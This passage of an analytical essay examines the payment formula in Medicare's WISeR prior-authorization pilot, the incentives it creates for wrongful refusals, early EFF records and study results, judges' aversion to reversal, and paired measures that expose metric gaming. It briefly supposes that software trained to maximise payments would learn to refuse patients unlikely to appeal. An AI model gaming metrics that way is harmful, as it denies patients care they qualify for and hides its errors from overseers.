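payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

With a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 10%, the company earns $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225 for a refusal at the highest quality score and $202.50 at the lowest. It earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it, or if an appeal succeeds. If CMS has already paid when an appeal succeeds, it takes the money back.

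The 120-day limit leaves a gap. If a company refuses a request in January and approves a new one for the same patient in June, the guide's criteria appear to let it keep the payment for January.

Appealing is also harder than resubmitting. The doctor must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it, so a patient who goes without the treatment has no claim to appeal.

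### What a wrong refusal earns

Suppose a request meets Medicare's rules. If the company approves it, it earns nothing. If the company refuses it, the result depends on *r*, the chance that a resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal. The company pays for handling resubmissions, so assume that each costs $50 and that doctors resubmit only the requests they go on to win:

expected gain = (1 − *r*) × payment − *r* × $50

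| Chance that a wrong refusal is overturned | Gain at full quality | Gain at the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $197.50 | $177.25 |
| 50% | $87.50 | $76.25 |
| 90% | −$22.50 | −$24.75 |

A wrong refusal loses money only if doctors overturn more than 82% of such refusals. At the lowest quality score, the threshold is 80%. The financial incentive therefore depends far more on how often doctors successfully challenge refusals than on the quality score.

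The multiplier applies to all of a company's refusals, so it is a somewhat stronger deterrent than the table suggests. A company with 10,000 standing refusals would earn $2.25 million at full quality and $225,000 less at the lowest score. But another 1,112 standing refusals would make up the loss, even if all of them were wrong.

These figures describe an incentive and don't show that any company acts on it. A company that refused too much might also lose its contract, which could cost it far more than 10% of its pay.

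### How CMS checks accuracy

CMS relies on several safeguards besides the clinician's review. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and can withhold pay or end a company's participation for poor performance. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company receives at most one payment per patient for a service, however many times it refuses the request.

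CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* argues that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time because they bear the cost of resubmissions. This argument holds when most doctors resubmit, but the table above shows that the cost is too small to matter when few do.

Audit results count towards the quality score, along with timeliness and other measures. The participant guide refers readers to a separate document, the WISeR Data Reporting Guide, for how each measure is scored. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained that document by suing CMS for records. EFF's index of the released records lists audit procedures, status reports and letters to the companies, but no audit results.

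The weight given to accuracy matters because the points are added together. If accuracy and timeliness each carried half the points, a company that was always on time could earn only 70% of the accuracy points and still score 85%, enough for full pay. A separate minimum score for accuracy would prevent this.

### The first results

In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records and criticised the quality multiplier for reducing pay by only 5% to 10%. Two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects answers within three days. Doctors reported that patients were in severe pain while waiting.

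The number of refusals does not show how many were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and companies may also refuse a request over a technical error in the paperwork. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that approval rates are expected to improve as doctors learn the documentation requirements. If that happens, the companies will look more generous without changing how they judge complete files.

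Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that EFF had released more than 800 further pages of records in October. The records include letters from CMS to four of the six companies, which Hanson describes in the *Newsweek* article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. It had learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and it questioned Virtix about blank letters and "denial patterns". The New Jersey and Arizona companies mostly blamed a rushed start. The letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

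The first outside study measured how much care patients received. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports no significant change in services outside the pilot, so a general fall in demand is an unlikely explanation. The data also include patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger.

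Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Reversal rates can't show this either. If a doctor stops requesting injections because the paperwork takes too long, there is no refusal to overturn.

The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress may stop it sooner. A House committee approved a bill in June that would bar federal money for it, and the temporary law now funding the government expires on 11 December.

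### Fewer reversals without better decisions

An organisation can reduce its reversals by making appeals harder. The Arizona company described its missing letters as a technical fault, but a company that wanted fewer reversals could withhold letters deliberately. CMS requires each refusal letter to explain the decision and how to resubmit the request. Without the letter, a doctor may not know what to correct.

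A company can also improve its figures by conceding every challenge, as in the earlier example of insurers' star ratings. In WISeR, a company could refuse 1,000 requests that meet the rules, then approve every one that is resubmitted. If doctors resubmit 400, the company earns $135,000 from the other 600 refusals and spends $20,000 handling the resubmissions. If nobody files a formal appeal, it has no reversals on appeal, even though all 1,000 refusals were wrong. Counting approvals after resubmission as reversals would reveal this practice.

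A company can avoid reversals by approving doubtful requests, since nobody appeals an approval. About a month before the launch, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would automatically approve all requests until its software was ready. Innovaccer earns nothing from approvals, so the policy would not raise its pay. But while such a policy lasts, a company has no reversals even though it checks no requests.

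In WISeR, supervision also depends on a doctor's approval rate. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and has 90% of them approved becomes exempt from review, normally for at least a year. Some doctors may reach 90% by no longer requesting unnecessary care, as CMS intends, but others may stop requesting care for patients who qualify but have complicated files.

The company also has an interest in a doctor's approval rate, because it earns nothing from refusals once the doctor is exempt from review. If a doctor has nine of ten requests approved, refusing one of those nine would lower the rate to 80% and keep the doctor under review. However, the company may prefer to exempt doctors whose requests cost more to review than it earns from occasionally refusing them.

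### Judges who avoid reversal

Judges' pay does not depend on how often they are reversed, but many dislike reversal because it is embarrassing and they may have to reopen the case. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, cites two studies as evidence that trial judges try to avoid reversal, then uses a mathematical model to work out the consequences. The judges in the model favour neither side, and the appeals court agrees with them about what the law requires. The losing side decides how much effort to put into finding a mistake that would persuade the appeals court to reverse the decision.

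Invented numbers show how this can distort decisions. Suppose a judge believes there is a 55% chance that the plaintiff, who has no lawyer, should win. The defendant is a large company that would expose a wrong ruling on appeal 80% of the time, while the plaintiff would manage it only 20% of the time. The risks of reversal are:

- ruling for the plaintiff: 45% chance of being wrong × 80% = 36%
- ruling for the defendant: 55% chance of being wrong × 20% = 11%

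A judge who cares enough about reversal will rule for the defendant, even though the plaintiff probably has the better case. Over many such cases, the judge's reversal rate falls while the error rate rises. The imbalance is common. Hübert reports that about 25% of the federal civil cases filed in 2016 had a plaintiff without a lawyer, while about 3% had a defendant without one.

In the model, appeals can also lead judges to put less effort into a case. The model does not estimate how often either effect occurs in real courts.

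Evidence from Arizona is consistent with judges responding to their reversal rates, but it has other explanations. Vakilifathi and Kousser (2020), in *Does Judicial Selection Affect Judicial Performance?*, compared 176 trial judges in 2,919 cases and found that appeals courts reversed elected judges less often than judges nominated by an expert commission. They suggest that elected judges aim for a low reversal rate because it signals quality to voters.

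Vakilifathi and Kousser treat a lower reversal rate as better performance, but cautious rulings could also lower the rate. Arizona elects judges only in its smaller counties and uses commissions in its larger ones. They adjust for case and judge characteristics, but litigants in Phoenix may still bring stronger appeals than those in a rural county.

In health insurance, a physician whose bonus depended on avoiding reversals would have a similar incentive. Only the patient's side can appeal, so the safest course is to approve doubtful requests from patients who seem likely to appeal and refuse those from patients who don't. Software trained on past requests could predict which doctors give up. Nothing in EFF's account of the WISeR records suggests that a company does this, but training a system to maximise payments would encourage it.

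### More agreement without better decisions

The easiest way to raise agreement is to show the second reviewer the first reviewer's answer or the AI's output. In the earlier example, this raised agreement by 18 percentage points without improving accuracy.

An organisation can also record decisions only after reviewers have settled their differences. The federal quality review of decisions on unemployment benefits separates independent scoring from reconciliation. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Conducting the Review* instructs states to keep the first reviewer's scores from the second until both have finished. The reviewers then compare every item and must agree before an official score enters the database. If they can't, the case goes to a third person, whose evaluation must be reconciled with one of the first two.

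The official scores would always show complete agreement, so only the two original sets can show how consistent the reviewers are.

Training can raise agreement even between blinded reviewers without improving their decisions. Suppose a health plan teaches its physicians to refuse every rehabilitation request that does not state how many hours of therapy the patient can manage. The instruction is easy to follow, so two physicians working separately will almost always agree on such files. If 20% of requests lack the statement and half of those patients meet the coverage rule, the plan wrongly refuses 10% of all requests. A test with an answer key would not catch the mistake if the people who designed the training also wrote the key.

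### The case for keeping the rates as targets

If CMS stopped using the rates and paid for every refusal, including those that doctors later overturned, WISeR companies would have even less reason to avoid wrong refusals. The rates are also available sooner than most audit results, and they can prompt closer inspection, as when CMS questioned Virtix about its denials.

Judges' dislike of reversal has benefits too. Hübert describes research showing that trial judges adjust their decisions to follow the appeals courts, which helps make the law consistent across courtrooms. In earlier models, appeals minimize errors if both sides are equally well informed or if judges don't mind being reversed. Patients and insurers are rarely equally well informed.

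The rates are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for setting pay. Pay could depend on a random audit instead. Suppose a company has 10,000 standing refusals worth $225 each, and an audit finds that 30% were wrong. CMS could withhold 30% of the $2.25 million, or $675,000, so that the wrong refusals would, on average, earn nothing. The quality multiplier can reduce the payment by at most $225,000.

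Such a rule would only remove the profit from wrong refusals. CMS would have to add a penalty to make companies lose money on them. It would also have to audit enough files that chance did not greatly affect a company's pay.

### Paired measures

If an organisation does keep a rate as a target, it can publish a second measure that gets worse when someone games the first. Consider the plan from the earlier audit example, with 10,000 requests, 1,200 denials and 205 reversals. Suppose managers receive a bonus for halving the reversals. The table compares three ways to earn it:

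| | Before | Discourages appeals | Approves doubtful requests | Corrects half of its wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 205 | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| Denials | 1,200 | 1,200 | 704 | 1,024 |
| Wrong denials | 353 | 353 | 177 | 177 |
| Wrong approvals | 440 | 440 | 760 | 440 |
| All wrong decisions | 793 | 793 | 937 | 617 |
| Uncontested denials that an audit would find wrong | 15% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
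| Approvals that an audit would find wrong | 5% | 5% | 8% | 5% |

All three earn the bonus, but only the last reduces the total number of errors. Discouraging appeals leaves more wrong denials uncorrected, which raises the error rate among uncontested denials. Approving doubtful requests lowers that rate but raises the error rate among approvals. The appeal rate would be a weaker check, because it falls both when the plan discourages appeals and when it makes fewer wrong denials.

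Each way of gaming a figure needs its own partner measure:

| Way to improve the figure | Figure that improves | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Make appeals harder | Reversals per denial | Error rate among uncontested denials |
| Concede every appeal | Losses at independent review | Error rate among first denials, and the share conceded without a review of the case |
| Refuse first, approve on resubmission | Reversals on appeal | Approvals after resubmission, per refusal |
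| Approve doubtful requests | Reversals per request | Error rate among approvals |
| Deter people from applying | Denials and reversals | Number of requests, compared with similar places |
| Show reviewers the earlier answer | Agreement rate | Agreement under blinded double review |
| Train reviewers to conform | Blinded agreement | Error rate by the standard of an outside panel |

American food aid already uses some of these pairs. The federal regulation on quality control, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires separate error rates for households that receive aid and households that a state has refused or cut off. States review their own samples, but the federal agency re-reviews part of this work before accepting a state's payment error rate.

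The second review matters because people can game an audit too. A company could send its auditors the tidiest files, or choose a panel that shares its reading of the rules. In the veterans' quality review, the attorneys worked for the board they were checking. Someone whose pay and reputation do not depend on the result should therefore choose the sample and the panel.
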